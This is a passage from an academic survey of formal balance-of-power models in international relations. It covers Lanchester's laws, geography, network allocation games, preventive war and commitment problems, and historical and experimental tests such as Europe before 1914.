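Everything so far has treated a side's strength as the sum of its members' strengths. Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer who wrote about air combat during the First World War, showed why a sum can be the wrong measure. If every unit on one side can fire at every unit on the other, each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemy units still firing. Lanchester's square law states that, for units of equal quality, the difference between the squares of the two numbers stays constant during the battle. If 100 units fight 60 to the end, the larger force wins with 80 left, because 100² − 60² = 80².

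Under the law, fighting enemies separately is a large advantage. Suppose a leader with 60 units, 37.5 percent of the total, faces four opponents with 25 each. If the four fight together, they win with 80 of their 100 units left. If the leader fights them one after another, it has about 55 units left after the first battle, 48 after the second, 42 after the third and 33 after the last. It has then destroyed all 100 opposing units without absorbing any of its opponents' resources.

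In general, a leader with L units beats a series of opponents if L² is greater than the sum of the squares of their sizes. For n equal opponents, this means that the leader's share must be

s > 1 / (1 + √n).

When the leader can fight its opponents one at a time, the threshold falls as their number grows. It is 41 percent against two opponents, one third against four, and one quarter against nine. The formula is the same as for opponents that hold back, with c equal to 1/√n for n opponents. Four opponents fought separately are therefore as weak against the leader as if they had united and committed only half of their forces.

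When the opponents are unequal, one can compare the square of the leader's resources with the sum of the squares of its opponents' resources. With resources of 120, 50, 50, 40 and 40, the leader would beat the other four in turn and finish with about 79 units. With 40, 35 and 25, the leader would fail, since 40² is only 1,600 and 35² + 25² is 1,850.

The result depends on how units fight. Where each can engage only one enemy at a time, as in hand-to-hand combat in a narrow pass, equally effective forces lose units one for one. The leader with 120 would then have 20 left after beating the two opponents with 50 each, and would lose to the next. Fighting opponents separately therefore brings no advantage, and the threshold is again one half. Attempts to fit Lanchester's laws to real battles have had mixed results, so the square law is more useful for showing that concentration can matter a great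 deal than for predicting any particular war.

Under the square law, the fighting strength of a force is the quality of its units times the square of their number. Thirty units of quality 1 therefore match 10 units of quality 9, since 1 × 30² and 9 × 10² are both 900. An analyst who multiplied quality by number without squaring the number would credit the smaller force with 90 and the larger with 30. The smaller force would look predominant, with three quarters of the total, although the two forces are evenly matched.

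Higher-quality units and separated opponents can also combine to lower the threshold further. If the leader's units have q times the quality of its opponents' units, and it fights n equal opponents in turn, it needs only 1/(1 + √(qn)) of all units. With four opponents and units four times as good, it needs one fifth, compared with one third if the four united against it.

These numbers apply only if the opponents stay apart. In Wagner's game they would not, because each has time to redirect its army before the leader grows too strong. Defeating them one at a time requires surprise, speed, distance, or opponents that prefer to wait. Powell's work makes such waiting less surprising.

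### Distance and the cost of war

A state's military strength also declines with distance from home. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, describes the United States, China and Russia as great powers that are each strongest in a different region. A state can therefore be predominant near home and weak elsewhere, so its share of world resources may not describe its position in any region.

If the leader can use only a fraction g of its strength against the others, it can conquer them when its share of total resources exceeds 1/(1 + g). If they can use only a fraction h of theirs against it, it is safe when its share is at least h/(1 + h). With both fractions at one half, the thresholds are two thirds and one third, the same as with a defender's advantage of 2. An ocean changes the thresholds much as a line of fortresses does, except that geography can affect one state differently from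 its neighbors.

In *The Geographical Imperatives of the Balance of Power in 3-Country Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1987) allowed a country's strength in their cooperative model to differ between attack and defense. They used the model to define two familiar roles in diplomatic history, the balancer and the central power. Their example of a central power is Germany between 1871 and 1945. As in their alliance model, only specific countries can be the balancer. A central power has to follow a different strategy from countries on the edge.

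Location can matter more than size. In one example, an island state has 45 units of resources, two mainland states have 30 and 25, and any force that crosses the sea loses half its strength.

- The mainland states together could land only 27.5 units on the island, so it is safe.
- The island could land 22.5 units, too few to conquer either mainland state.
- If the state with 30 attacked the one with 25, the island could rescue the victim, because 25 and 22.5 make 47.5.

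The island is the strongest of the three but threatens nobody. It can also decide any war between the other two, which makes it a natural balancer. Without the sea, its 45 units would be enough to defeat either neighbor alone, so the two would have to ally to survive.

Location also complicates the measurement of resources. In *Geography, balancers, and central powers*, a chapter of their 1989 book, Niou, Ordeshook and Rose write that a basic difficulty for any comprehensive theory is defining a country's resources so that they sum up the strategic problem its leaders face. They open the chapter with Stephen Walt's quip that a Soviet planner with one wish should ask to move the country somewhere else. In the book as a whole, they conclude that the concepts of balancer and central power fundamentally conflict.

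The cost of war affects whether an actor wants to attack, not whether it can win. Snyder noted that Niou and colleagues assumed costless war only to simplify the model and that the assumption did not affect their results. This is plausible as long as the larger side always wins. An actor with 60 units is then certain to take the remaining 40, so it still gains 30 after losing 10 in the war.

Costs have a larger effect when battles are uncertain. Suppose m equals 2 and a war against all the others costs the leader 10 percent of the total resources, whether it wins or loses. If the leader cares about its average result, it gains by attacking only when its share is between about 61 and 88 percent. Below that range the risk of defeat is too high, and above it too little is left to win. If the war costs more than about 15 percent of the total, no share makes the attack worthwhile. The fixed cost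 probably makes the upper limit too low, since crushing a few small opponents should take fewer resources than defeating large ones. The lower limit is more robust, and it means that costs can protect the others even when the leader holds well over half of the resources.

### Networks of enemies

An army in peacetime usually has to watch several borders at once, and not every neighbor is an enemy. Several models therefore describe how each state would divide its strength among the others instead of which coalition forms.

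In Özgüler's model, every state is a rival of every other and divides all of its strength among them. He compared the strength that the two states in each pair direct at each other. If four states have 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 units of strength, the first can direct 0.38 at the second, 0.33 at the third and 0.28 at the fourth, and each of those three can match the first exactly while also matching the other two. Özgüler called this a bilateral equilibrium and found that it prevails in a world without a hegemon if all states pursue their security cautiously and ambitiously, which leaves them equally insecure. He considered this equilibrium precarious and harder to reach with many powers than with two.

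A state's strength is hard to divide among fronts on paper. A Turkish destroyer at the Russian maritime border in the Black Sea can reach the Aegean within a day to defend the border with Greece, so it is unclear whether to count it on one front or both. If mobile forces count on every front, a state's commitments can add up to more than its resources, and a comparison of totals understates what the state can do.

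Li and Morse (2018) added friendships between countries in *The Power Allocation Game on A Network*. Each country divides its power between helping its friends and attacking its enemies. Its support is what its friends send plus what it directs against its enemies, and the threat to it is what its enemies direct against it. A country is safe if its support exceeds the threat, precarious if the two are equal, and unsafe if the threat exceeds its support.

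Suppose three countries have power 8, 6 and 4 and are all enemies. The first directs 5 against the second and 3 against the third, and each directs the same amount back. The second and third each direct 1 against the other. All three have used up their power and all are precarious. Li and Morse call this a balanced equilibrium. When all countries are enemies, such an equilibrium exists if and only if no country has more power than all the others combined, so the threshold is again half of total power, even though the game has no coalitions.

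Besides the balanced equilibrium, the same game has equilibria in which only one country survives, and it can be any of the three. The weakest survives, for example, if the first country directs 6 against the second and 2 against the third, the second directs everything against the first, and the third directs 3 against the first and 1 against the second. The first then faces a threat of 9 with support of 8, and the second a threat of 7 with support of 6. The third faces a threat of only 2 with support of 4, because the other two direct most of their resources against each other. Li and Morse compared this with Catherine the Great, who in 1791 wanted to entangle Austria and Prussia in French affairs so that she would be free to act.

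When some countries are not enemies, a balanced equilibrium requires each country's own enemies to have at least as much power as it does. A state with 30 percent of all power is far below half, but it exceeds this threshold if its only enemy has 20 percent. With two hostile camps, the combined enemies of every group within a camp must have at least as much power as the group. Suppose one camp has countries with power 10 and 2, and the other has two countries with 6 each. The camps are equal, but if the country with 10 has only one enemy, that enemy has only 6, so there is no balanced equilibrium.

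Zhang, Li and Mei (2025), in *Power Allocation Games on Signed Networks*, allowed countries to sacrifice a friend when this brings a greater gain elsewhere. Each country first makes sure that it is not in danger, then tries to have as many friends as possible out of danger and as few enemies as possible safe. If all countries are enemies, they can never all be safe at once. If one has more power than the rest combined, it is the only safe country in every equilibrium, since it can match each of the others in full with some power left over. If no country has that much power, there is always an equilibrium in which no country is safe.

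This reading of the region below one half is bleaker than that of the 1986 model, in which every essential actor could survive. Zhang and colleagues describe widespread vulnerability, with insecurity spread evenly when there is no predominant actor. The two readings differ partly because of how the terms are defined, since a precarious country holds its own and loses nothing. Zhang and colleagues also proved that there is always some equilibrium in which no country is in danger and friends send each other no help, and they noted that it is structurally similar to the Non-Aligned Movement. But in an example with six countries, a different equilibrium leaves two of them in danger, and neither the division of power nor the network determines which of the two equilibria will occur.

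In these games, a predominant country is safe but does not absorb anyone, so predominance is less alarming than in the models of conquest. Zhang and colleagues took a step towards growth by letting a safe country gain a unit of power on its turn and a country in danger lose one. In their simulations, with the amount of hostility fixed, networks closer to what they call structural balance ended with more power on average and less inequality. One example of structural balance is a world of two camps that are friendly within and hostile towards each other.

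## Growth past one half and preventive action

In the models of conquest, an actor reaches one half by taking resources from others or receiving them as a payment, so at least one other actor has to let it happen. Growth removes this check, because an actor whose economy grows faster than everyone else's can pass one half without allies. Niou and Ordeshook took up this problem in their 1987 article on preventive war, an attack a state makes now because it expects the balance of strength to shift against it.

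### Defense now or growth later

The 1987 model has two periods. In the first, each actor divides its resources between defense and investment. Defense protects the actor in the first period, but only invested resources grow, and the actor cannot fight with them until the second. To be safe, an actor has to be essential in both periods.

Suppose four actors have 120, 80, 60 and 40 units, and each keeps 40 for defense. None of them can keep less while the others keep 40. If actor 1 kept only 39, any two of the others would have 80 of the 159 units under arms, which is a majority, so no coalition would need actor 1. Actor 4 has only 40 units, so it can invest nothing.

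| | Actor 1 | Actor 2 | Actor 3 | Actor 4 | Actor 1's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources now | 120 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| Kept for defense | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | |
| Invested | 80 | 40 | 20 | 0 | |
| Next period, growth rate 2 | 280 | 160 | 100 | 40 | 48% |
| Next period, growth rate 3 | 360 | 200 | 120 | 40 | 50% |
| Next period, growth rate 4 | 440 | 240 | 140 | 40 | 51% |

At a growth rate of 4, each invested unit becomes five. Actor 1's 80 invested units become 400, and with the 40 it kept it has 440. The others have 420 together, so Actor 1 has become predominant.

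The critical growth rate is 3. If the growth rate is r, actor 1 ends with 40 + 80(1 + r) and the others with 120 + 60(1 + r). The two sides are equal when 20(1 + r) = 80, so r = 3.

All four actors earn the same return on what they invest, but the leader still pulls ahead because smaller actors must devote a larger share of their resources to safety. Each actor needs 40 units for this, which is a third of what actor 1 has and everything actor 4 has. At a growth rate of 4, actor 1's resources multiply by 3.7, while actor 4's do not grow.

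A rate of 3 means that an investment quadruples in one period. This can represent slow growth because the length of a period is not fixed in the model. At 3 percent a year, an investment quadruples in about 47 years. The actors would revise their choices over that time, so the example describes slow growth only loosely.

### Stopping the leader, or paying someone else's price

Actors 2, 3 and 4 together have 180 units today, and actor 1 has 120. If the growth rate is 4, they will have 420 in the next period and actor 1 will have 440. If they want to fight actor 1 while they have more resources, they have to do it now.

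Niou and Ordeshook found that the threatened actors have alternatives to a war against the leader, including a coalition against a smaller actor. In the example above, actor 4 needs all 40 of its units for defense, so they earn nothing. Suppose the other three actors take them, with 10 going to actor 1 and 15 each to actors 2 and 3. They now have 130, 95 and 75. If each still keeps 40 for defense, actor 1 invests 90, and actors 2 and 3 together also invest 90. Actors 2 and 3 also have 80 units in defense, compared with actor 1's 40, so actor 1 cannot pass one half at any growth rate.

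Actors 2 and 3 need actor 1's consent because they have only 140 of the 300 units. Actor 1 might agree, since it would gain 10 units and avoid a war against all the others. Actor 4, which was never a danger to anyone, would bear the entire loss. It would presumably respond by proposing the war against actor 1 that the plan was meant to avoid, and we cannot tell from the resource totals which proposal would win.

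In theory, another solution uses fewer resources. If actor 1 gave 10 units to actor 2, the division would be 110, 90, 60, 40. If each actor then put 40 units into defense, actor 1 would invest 70 and the others 70 in total, so again actor 1 could never hold more than half of all resources. In the basic model, weak actors give resources to the strongest so that it does not attack them, but here the strongest has a reason to give resources to a weaker actor, provided it believes that the others would otherwise attack.

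### Whether the others act in time

In the models without growth, no actor in a stable system can become predominant, because its partners see the danger and refuse to help. When resources grow, this holds only if the others foresee the danger, know what the leader is doing, and form a coalition while they can still win.

The example leaves little room for error in any of these. The leader ends with 48 percent if the growth rate is 2 and with 51 percent if it is 4, so a moderate error in the forecast gives the wrong answer about who will rule. Even when the growth rate is known exactly, small differences in investment matter. At a rate of 4, actor 1 finishes just below half if it invests 74 units and just above half if it invests 76, so a leader that could hide two units of investment could hide its intention to pass one half.

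Preventive war depends on what leaders expect, and expectations leave little evidence. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* gives this as the reason the argument is hard to test statistically. Tests need a measure of the shifts in power that leaders foresaw, but the usual data record only the power that states had.

The time available is easier to calculate. Let s be the leader's share of all resources, and suppose that the ratio of its resources to everyone else's rises by a factor g each year. That ratio starts at s/(1 − s), and the leader reaches one half when it equals 1. This takes

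t = ln((1 − s)/s) / ln(g) years.

A leader with 20 percent has one unit for every four that the others have. If g is 2, the leader has two for every four after one year and four for every four after two years, when it holds exactly half.

| Leader's share now | g = 1.03 | g = 1.1 | g = 1.5 | g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74 years | 23 years | 5.4 years | 3.2 years |
| 20% | 47 years | 15 years | 3.4 years | 2.0 years |
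| 30% | 29 years | 8.9 years | 2.1 years | 1.2 years |
| 40% | 14 years | 4.3 years | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |

Between countries, g is usually close to 1. If the leader's economy grows by 5 percent a year and the rest by 2 percent, g is 1.05/1.02, or about 1.03. The formula applies only if this gap in growth lasts, and such gaps seldom last 47 years.

A coalition also needs time to notice the danger, agree on terms and mobilize. If this takes T years, the coalition has to start before the leader's share reaches 1/(1 + gᵀ). If it needs three years, the limit is 48 percent when g is 1.03, 43 percent when g is 1.1, 23 percent when g is 1.5 and 11 percent when g is 2. When growth is fast, the coalition has to start while the leader still looks like one actor among many and its neighbors are least likely to agree that it is a threat.

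Growth also undermines the resting point of the basic model, because a leader with exactly half the resources becomes predominant within a year if it outgrows the others by even 1 percent. Partners that expect such growth should stop the leader below half, and how far below depends on g.

If defenders have an advantage, the leader needs longer to conquer the others, but they also lose the chance of a preventive war sooner. Suppose attackers need twice the defenders' strength, and a leader with 20 percent of all resources doubles its resources relative to the others each year. The others can defeat it only during the first year, until it has a third of all resources. It can conquer them only after the third year, when it has two thirds. In the two years between, neither side can win by attacking, and the others can only use the time to grow.

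A state's wealth may also grow without adding to its military strength. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* contrasts Japan and Germany, whose economies rose rapidly in the 1980s, with Iran. Japan and Germany chose not to build powerful armed forces or nuclear weapons, and the United States never considered them a security threat. Iran was if anything declining relative to the United States, yet a decision to acquire nuclear weapons would transform the relationship. If the dangerous shifts come from such decisions and not from growth itself, rivals have a specific event to watch for and bargain about, which a steady rise in national income does not provide.

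### Whether shares near one half are peaceful

The old dispute over which divisions of power bring peace has two main schools. One favors an even division because it restrains everyone's demands. The other favors a preponderance because the strong side can get its way without fighting and the weak side would be foolish to fight.

In *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, Powell (1996) found both schools wrong in a model of two states bargaining over territory. State 1 holds a fraction q of the territory and would win a war with probability p. The states take turns proposing a new division, and each can accept the other's proposal, refuse it or attack. War gives the winner all the territory but harms both sides. Both know p, but neither knows how much war would harm the other.

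When power shifts against a state, it becomes more willing to accept any given demand, but its rival also demands more. These changes have opposite effects on the risk of war, and which effect is larger depends on how much territory each state already holds. If a state's share of the territory matches its chance of winning, it has nothing to gain from war that would make up for the cost of fighting. If its chance of winning is much larger than its share, it has a reason to fight, and its opponent has to guess how much would satisfy it.

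Suppose state 1 holds 0.4 of the territory but would win a war with probability 0.7. Each side's cost of war, measured as a fraction of the whole territory, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. State 2 has to decide what to offer.

- If war would cost state 2 only 0.2, it offers nothing beyond the present 0.4. State 1 attacks if its own cost is below 0.3, so the chance of war is 30 percent.
- If war would cost state 2 as much as 0.8, it offers 0.6. State 1 then attacks only if its cost is below 0.1, and the chance is 10 percent.

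Averaged over all the costs state 2 might have, the chance of war is 21 percent. Powell's general formula, with D for the gap between p and q, is

D − D² when D is at most 1/2, and 1/4 when D is larger.

War is therefore impossible when power and benefits match exactly, even if one state has 90 percent of both. The ceiling of one quarter comes from the assumed range of costs, so it has no meaning as a forecast. The central finding holds under much weaker assumptions. As long as neither state is risk-seeking, the chance of war is zero when benefits match power, whatever the states believe about each other's costs.

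Statistical studies of the question had reached contradictory answers. Powell's explanation was that they measured the division of power but generally left out the division of benefits, which biases the results if the two tend to move together.

The model has only two states, so it cannot show whether a coalition would form, as Powell acknowledged. It can still show the threat that a leader near one half and a united opposition would pose to each other. In the table, each side's share of the benefits equals its share of resources, and the contest success function from the previous sections gives its chance of winning.

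| Leader's share | Chance of war, m = 1 | m = 2 | Larger side always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 12% | 21% |
| 45% | 0% | 5% | 25% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 55% | 0% | 5% | 25% |

When m is 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the resources, and nobody has anything to gain from war. When m is 2, shares close to half are fairly safe. When the larger side always wins, a leader with 45 percent has no chance against a united opposition, while one with 55 percent could take everything. Shares close to half are then the most dangerous of all, apart from half itself. A near-even division thus becomes less peaceful as an advantage in strength becomes more decisive.

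Growth also raises the risk of war when benefits lag behind power. If a leader's chance of winning rises from 20 to 45 percent while it still has only 20 percent of the benefits, the formula gives a 19 percent chance of war. If its benefits had kept pace, the chance would have stayed at zero.

### Why a declining state may refuse a good offer

In Powell's 1996 model, power does not change, and states that know each other's costs never fight because a dissatisfied state receives enough to satisfy it. Shifting power can produce war even when states have complete information, because a rising state cannot credibly promise how it will behave once it is stronger.

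In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell models two states that divide a stream of benefits each year but cannot bind themselves to future divisions. Fighting becomes unavoidable when the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus, the amount the two states together save by not fighting.

Suppose each year's benefits are worth 1 unit and the whole stream, with later years discounted, is worth 10. War destroys a fifth of that, so the winner gets 8. State 2 has a 60 percent chance of winning a war today but will have only a 20 percent chance next year.

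1. If state 2 fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 8 = 4.8.
2. Next year, state 1 could get 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 by fighting, so nobody will be able to hold it to less. Of the 10 units then at stake, at most 3.6 remain for state 2, which are worth 3.24 today.
3. Even if state 1 also gives up all of this year's benefits, state 2 gets only 4.24.

State 2 therefore attacks, although the war destroys 2 units that the states could have shared. State 1 would promise a larger share of the future, but state 2 knows that state 1 would not keep the promise. If state 2's chance next year were 30 percent instead of 20, state 1 could credibly promise to leave it as much as 4.96, and a peaceful deal would be possible.

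This required a fall from 60 to below 28 percent in a single year. Powell admitted that the size of the shift may make the explanation look suspect. States can also respond to decline by spending more on arms, which reduces the shift. In the 1987 model, for example, an actor that expects trouble can adjust its investment.

Such collapses are most plausible when the leader's share is near one half. If a leader with 40 percent of resources doubles them relative to the rest within a year, its share rises to 57 percent. When m is 1, the others' chance of defeating it drops from 60 to 43 percent, and in the setting above a deal is still possible. When m is 4, their chance falls from 84 to 24 percent, and no credible offer can compensate them. If the leader instead grew 3 percent a year relative to the rest, their chance would fall by less than 2 points in a year.

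Colin Krainin (2017) derived a condition under which gradual but persistent shifts in power also lead to preventive war, sometimes only after a delay. In the example, suppose that state 2's chance of winning a war drops by 15 percentage points a year and reaches zero after four years. No single year's drop rules out a deal. But if state 2 stays at peace, it can get at most all the benefits of those four years, worth 3.44 today, plus whatever state 1 would have to leave it afterwards, worth 1.31. The total, 4.75, is slightly less than the 4.8 it expects from fighting at once. Krainin's result makes the commitment problem more relevant to ordinary economic growth than Powell's doubts suggest, though a decline to complete helplessness in four years is still fast by historical standards.

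Payments can cause the same problem when the thing transferred is itself a source of strength. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modeled two states that bargain repeatedly over territory, with each division determining their odds of winning a war in the next round. A concession makes the rival stronger and leads to further demands. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that large, rapid shifts in power cause war in Fearon's model, as they do when one state grows faster than the other. In the basic balance-of-power model, the remaining actors stop further demands when a state reaches half of all resources, but with only two states, no third party can do this.

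Powell used Britain in 1939 to argue that better information does not always prevent war. British leaders were uncertain about Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s, and they made concessions partly to test how much he wanted. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, they grew more certain of his aims and concluded that they would rather fight than meet his demands. This is inconsistent with a model in which full knowledge always brings a settlement.

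He also described a motive for war that does not depend on shifting power. A state may find that keeping an army to deter its rival forever costs more than fighting once to remove the threat. Faster growth in resources raises the cost of an armed peace and so makes a war that would end the need for arms more attractive. In the 1987 example, the 40 units that each actor keeps under arms would have become 200 if it had been safe to invest them.

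### Several growing states

Most of this work concerns pairs of states. In *Multilateral War Bargaining*, Krainin modeled three states that divide benefits once, with full information, and found that they always avoid war. In the model, the threat of war affects only who allies with whom.

In *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems*, Krainin and Wiseman (2016) let any number of countries bargain over time while their strength varies, partly by chance and partly according to how much they consume. The countries still know everything about one another, but if they care enough about the future, war is inevitable and spreads quickly through the whole system. In the static model with three states, the threat of war sorted the states into alliances but did not lead to fighting.

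It is surprising that patience is dangerous here, because in many repeated games it helps the players cooperate. A likely reason is that a patient state weighs a one-time loss from war against control of the benefits in all later years. When it happens to be strong, it knows that its strength will not last and that victory would make the advantage permanent. An impatient state gives more weight to the immediate damage.

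For countries with limited patience, Krainin and Wiseman found that peace is easier when they are equally strong or when something preserves existing inequalities. The number of countries has no consistent effect. These results fit neither side of the old debate over whether equality or preponderance keeps the peace. An unequal system can be peaceful if countries expect the inequality to last, but growth destroys that expectation. A leading country with a steady 45 percent of resources may be less of a problem for its neighbors than one that has grown from 20 to 35 percent in a few years.

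A preventive war does not necessarily solve the problem that caused it. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, objected that the standard explanation leaves out how fighting resolves the commitment problem. Suppose, using the 1987 numbers, that actors 2, 3 and 4 destroy actor 1 and divide its 120 units in proportion to their own strength. They then have about 133, 100 and 67. If each keeps 67 units for defense and invests the rest, actor 2 passes one half at any growth rate above 1. The critical rate for actor 1 before the war was 3, so the victors now face the same danger at a lower growth rate. An equal division, with 100 units each, would avoid this, but actor 2 would gain only 20 units from the war and actor 4 would gain 60.

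Phillips and Wolford (2021), in *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, report that at least two members of the winning coalition later went to war with each other in 12 of the 26 cases since 1815. In their model, shifting power among the victors can undermine the settlement, while a defeated enemy that is still strong and wants revenge can hold the victors together. On that logic, the three weaker actors might do better to take only 10 units from actor 1, leaving it with 110. This would keep actor 1 below one half but strong enough that the other three still need one another. The historical count includes wars with many causes, however, and does not show how many of the 12 coalitions broke up because one member had outgrown the rest.

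## Tests on history, human players, simulations and language models

Phillips and Wolford's count of broken coalitions covers what happens after a victory, but the main claims of the balance-of-power models are about what happens before one. In these models, a coalition can hold back a leader with less than half of all resources, but not one with more. When the leader has less than half, the actors in danger are the inessential ones, which belong to no minimal winning coalition. Researchers have looked for evidence in history, in games between people, in computer simulations and, most recently, in games between language models.

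The formal models do not predict that states ally against whichever of them is strongest, an older idea that is easy to confuse with these claims. Among actors with 120, 100 and 80 units, a coalition may attack the leader or the second actor, and a victim may transfer resources to the leader instead of fighting it. Finding few historical alliances against leading powers is therefore evidence against Wright's "invincible combination", but not necessarily against Niou and Ordeshook.

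The claim that essential actors can save themselves is hard to test for another reason. If no state disappears in a century, that could be because the claim is true or because nobody wanted to attack. The best evidence would come from a list of states that did disappear, with a note of whether any winning coalition had needed each one.

### Seven players on the Internet

In Van Belle's 1998 study, people played a seven-player simulation of realist international politics, in which players could lose all their power and drop out. Because they played over the Internet, he could collect a very large number of games in a short time. He drew five hypotheses from four propositions about the division of power, the number of actors and stability, which he took from the work of Wagner and of Niou, Ordeshook and Rose. He then compared the divisions of power that arose during play with the number of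 players left at the end. He described the study as an intermediate step between formal theory and the real world, because his players faced a much more complicated situation than the actors in the models do.

He reported clear statistical results when he examined the relationships one at a time, but "a modest surprise" when he analyzed several variables together, which he used to suggest further theoretical and empirical work. One reason to expect difficulty in the joint analysis is that the number of players and the division of power change together. Seven equal players hold 14 percent each, while three equal survivors hold 33 percent each. Games with fewer players therefore tend to have a larger leader, which makes the two effects hard to separate statistically.

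With seven players, as with four, the leader's share is a poor guide to who is safe. Suppose the total is 300.

| Division | Leader's share | Players that are inessential |
|---|---|---|
| 120, 30, 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 40% | None |
| 90, 90, 80, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 30% | The four smallest |

In the first division, the leader and one small player have exactly 150, so they need one more partner to win, which can be any of the other players. In the second, any two of the large players can win without help, while one large player and all four small ones have at most 130.

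The main weakness of Van Belle's design is that the players had little at stake. The models assume that no gain is worth a chance of elimination, but a player eliminated from an Internet game loses only the game. Some players would probably accept a gamble that no government would, and a few might enjoy betraying a partner for its own sake.

Van Belle returned to the seven-player game in *Regime change and system stability* (2000) to study changes of domestic regime. These changes increased the threats to players' survival, even though he had designed the simulation to isolate the effects of the international system. The formal models have no domestic politics, so they omit this danger.

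*Diplomatic Relations in a Virtual World* analyzes the online game Eve Online, in which players form political alliances that differ in size and power. It tests whether relations within groups of three alliances follow structural balance theory, which holds, roughly, that the enemy of an enemy becomes a friend. Players' behavior largely conformed to a multipolar version of the theory, which allows for more than two hostile camps. The study does not test the majority-resources threshold, but it bears on an assumption behind that threshold in Niou and Ordeshook's model, that actors choose partners only by the current division of resources and the current threat. Structural balance theory instead explains today's friendships by other friendships and enmities.

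### Europe before 1914

Niou and colleagues tested their theory on European history in two chapters of the 1989 book, which cover the formation of alliances among the great powers from 1871 to 1914 and the resolution of European conflicts from 1875 to 1914. The period suits a theory of shifting coalitions because the same few governments negotiated with one another for four decades. It is less suited to testing claims about which states survive, because none of the great powers disappeared before 1914. The observations also come from a single system, so they are not independent of one another.

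Any such test needs a number for each country's resources, and the result depends heavily on which measure is used. Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) includes figures for military personnel in 1914 and steel production in 1913. The shares below, and the conclusions about which countries were essential, follow from those figures and the model's definitions. The 1989 book uses a different measure, and these conclusions are not its findings.

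| Power | Soldiers and sailors, 1914 | Share | Steel, 1913 (million tons) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,352,000 | 30% | 4.8 | 13% |
| France | 910,000 | 20% | 4.6 | 12% |
| Germany | 891,000 | 20% | 17.6 | 46% |
| Britain | 532,000 | 12% | 7.7 | 20% |
| Austria-Hungary | 444,000 | 10% | 2.6 | 7% |
| Italy | 345,000 | 8% | 0.9 | 2% |

Russia had the largest share of manpower, though far less than half, while Germany had the largest share of steel and was close to predominance. A government that judged power by manpower had little reason to fear any single state, but one that judged it by steel had reason to act quickly.

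Italy is inessential in both columns, but only narrowly in the first. Russia, Britain and Italy together had 2,229,000 men, while France, Germany and Austria-Hungary had 2,245,000. With 17,000 more men, Italy would have completed a winning coalition and so become essential. No count of armies in 1914 is accurate to 17,000 men, and a difference that small would mean little anyway, because soldiers differed in training and equipment.

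Later events fit this simple application of the theory poorly. Both sides bid for Italy's support in 1914 and 1915, although by these numbers nobody needed it, and Italy ended the war larger than before. Austria-Hungary, which was essential by either measure, ceased to exist in 1918, partly because its own nationalities broke away, which the model cannot represent. The case also shows that being essential protects an actor only weakly once a large war has begun, because the others can no longer easily change sides.

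### When great powers allied against the leader

Jack Levy and William Thompson studied a larger sample, the great powers over the last five centuries. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) compares coalitions in the European system and the global maritime system. Coalitions against a would-be hegemon were frequent in Europe and much less frequent at sea, where greater concentration of power led to fewer and smaller coalitions against the leader. States also allied with the leading sea power more often than against it.

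In an earlier article, from 2005, the two had looked for the point at which European powers began to resist the strongest state. They found no general tendency to ally against it, but a strong one once it held about a third or more of the great powers' military capabilities. This is some of the best statistical support for the claim that coalitions form below one half. It is also consistent with the models, in which a leader with a third of all resources already matches opponents that commit only half of theirs, and a coalition against a fast-growing leader has to act well before the leader reaches half.

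The evidence from the sea has two possible explanations. Levy and Thompson argue that sea powers want access to markets more than other great powers' territory, so their strength threatens other great powers less. If so, the threshold of half the resources does not apply, because nobody expects the leader to absorb anyone. Alternatively, a navy that dominates the oceans may be too strong for the other powers to challenge, so they give up, as they do in the models when one actor holds more than half the resources. The two explanations predict different responses to a strong sea power that starts to seize territory. If Levy and Thompson are right, coalitions should form against it.

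European history offers little evidence about what happens when one state holds more than half of the military resources, since probably no state has held that share of the continent's total for long. France under Napoleon and Germany under Hitler briefly came closest, but both were defeated by coalitions that drew on Russia and on powers overseas. Whether either was predominant depends on where one draws the boundary of the system, which even perfect data on armies would not settle.

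Counts of alliances can also mislead, as Fiammenghi (2011) argued from the Napoleonic Wars in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*. Many states sided with France out of fear or greed, Austria fought almost alone in 1809, and during the 1812 campaign Russia's only allies were the forces fighting France in Spain and Portugal. A count would show most states siding with the strongest, but it would give Denmark and Saxony, which could do little to France, the same weight as Austria, Britain and Russia, which could threaten its survival and repeatedly did. Fiammenghi proposed measuring the strongest state's security instead of the number of states on each side.

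Fiammenghi's theory has two thresholds. A weak state becomes more secure as it grows, because it attracts allies and deters rivals. Past the first threshold, further growth makes it less secure, because its allies need no more protection and begin to fear it, and neutral states take sides. If it keeps growing, it eventually reaches what he calls the absolute security threshold, where no coalition can defeat it and the other states join it because they have no alternative. In the basic balance-of-power model, this second threshold is half of all resources. Fiammenghi gave neither threshold a number, so his theory is easier to fit to history after the fact than to test.

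Fiammenghi illustrated the rising part of the curve with the United States at the time of the Louisiana Purchase, and the peak with Britain and Russia after 1815, when both held back although each was a potential European hegemon. Germany in 1905 was stronger but less secure than it had been under Bismarck in 1887. These comparisons are plausible, and they raise a difficulty that Fiammenghi recognized. If growth past a certain point reliably made states less safe, governments should have learned to stop, and Europe should have seen fewer failed attempts to dominate it. His answer is that a state past the first threshold may be aiming for the second, where it would be safe again.

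He also noted that realists can explain either result, by citing the theory of balancing if states ally against the leader and the theory of hegemony if one state dominates for a long time. The formal models avoid some of this criticism because they give the share of resources at which one result replaces the other, but only if the researcher fixes the measure of resources before looking at the outcome.

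### State systems outside modern Europe

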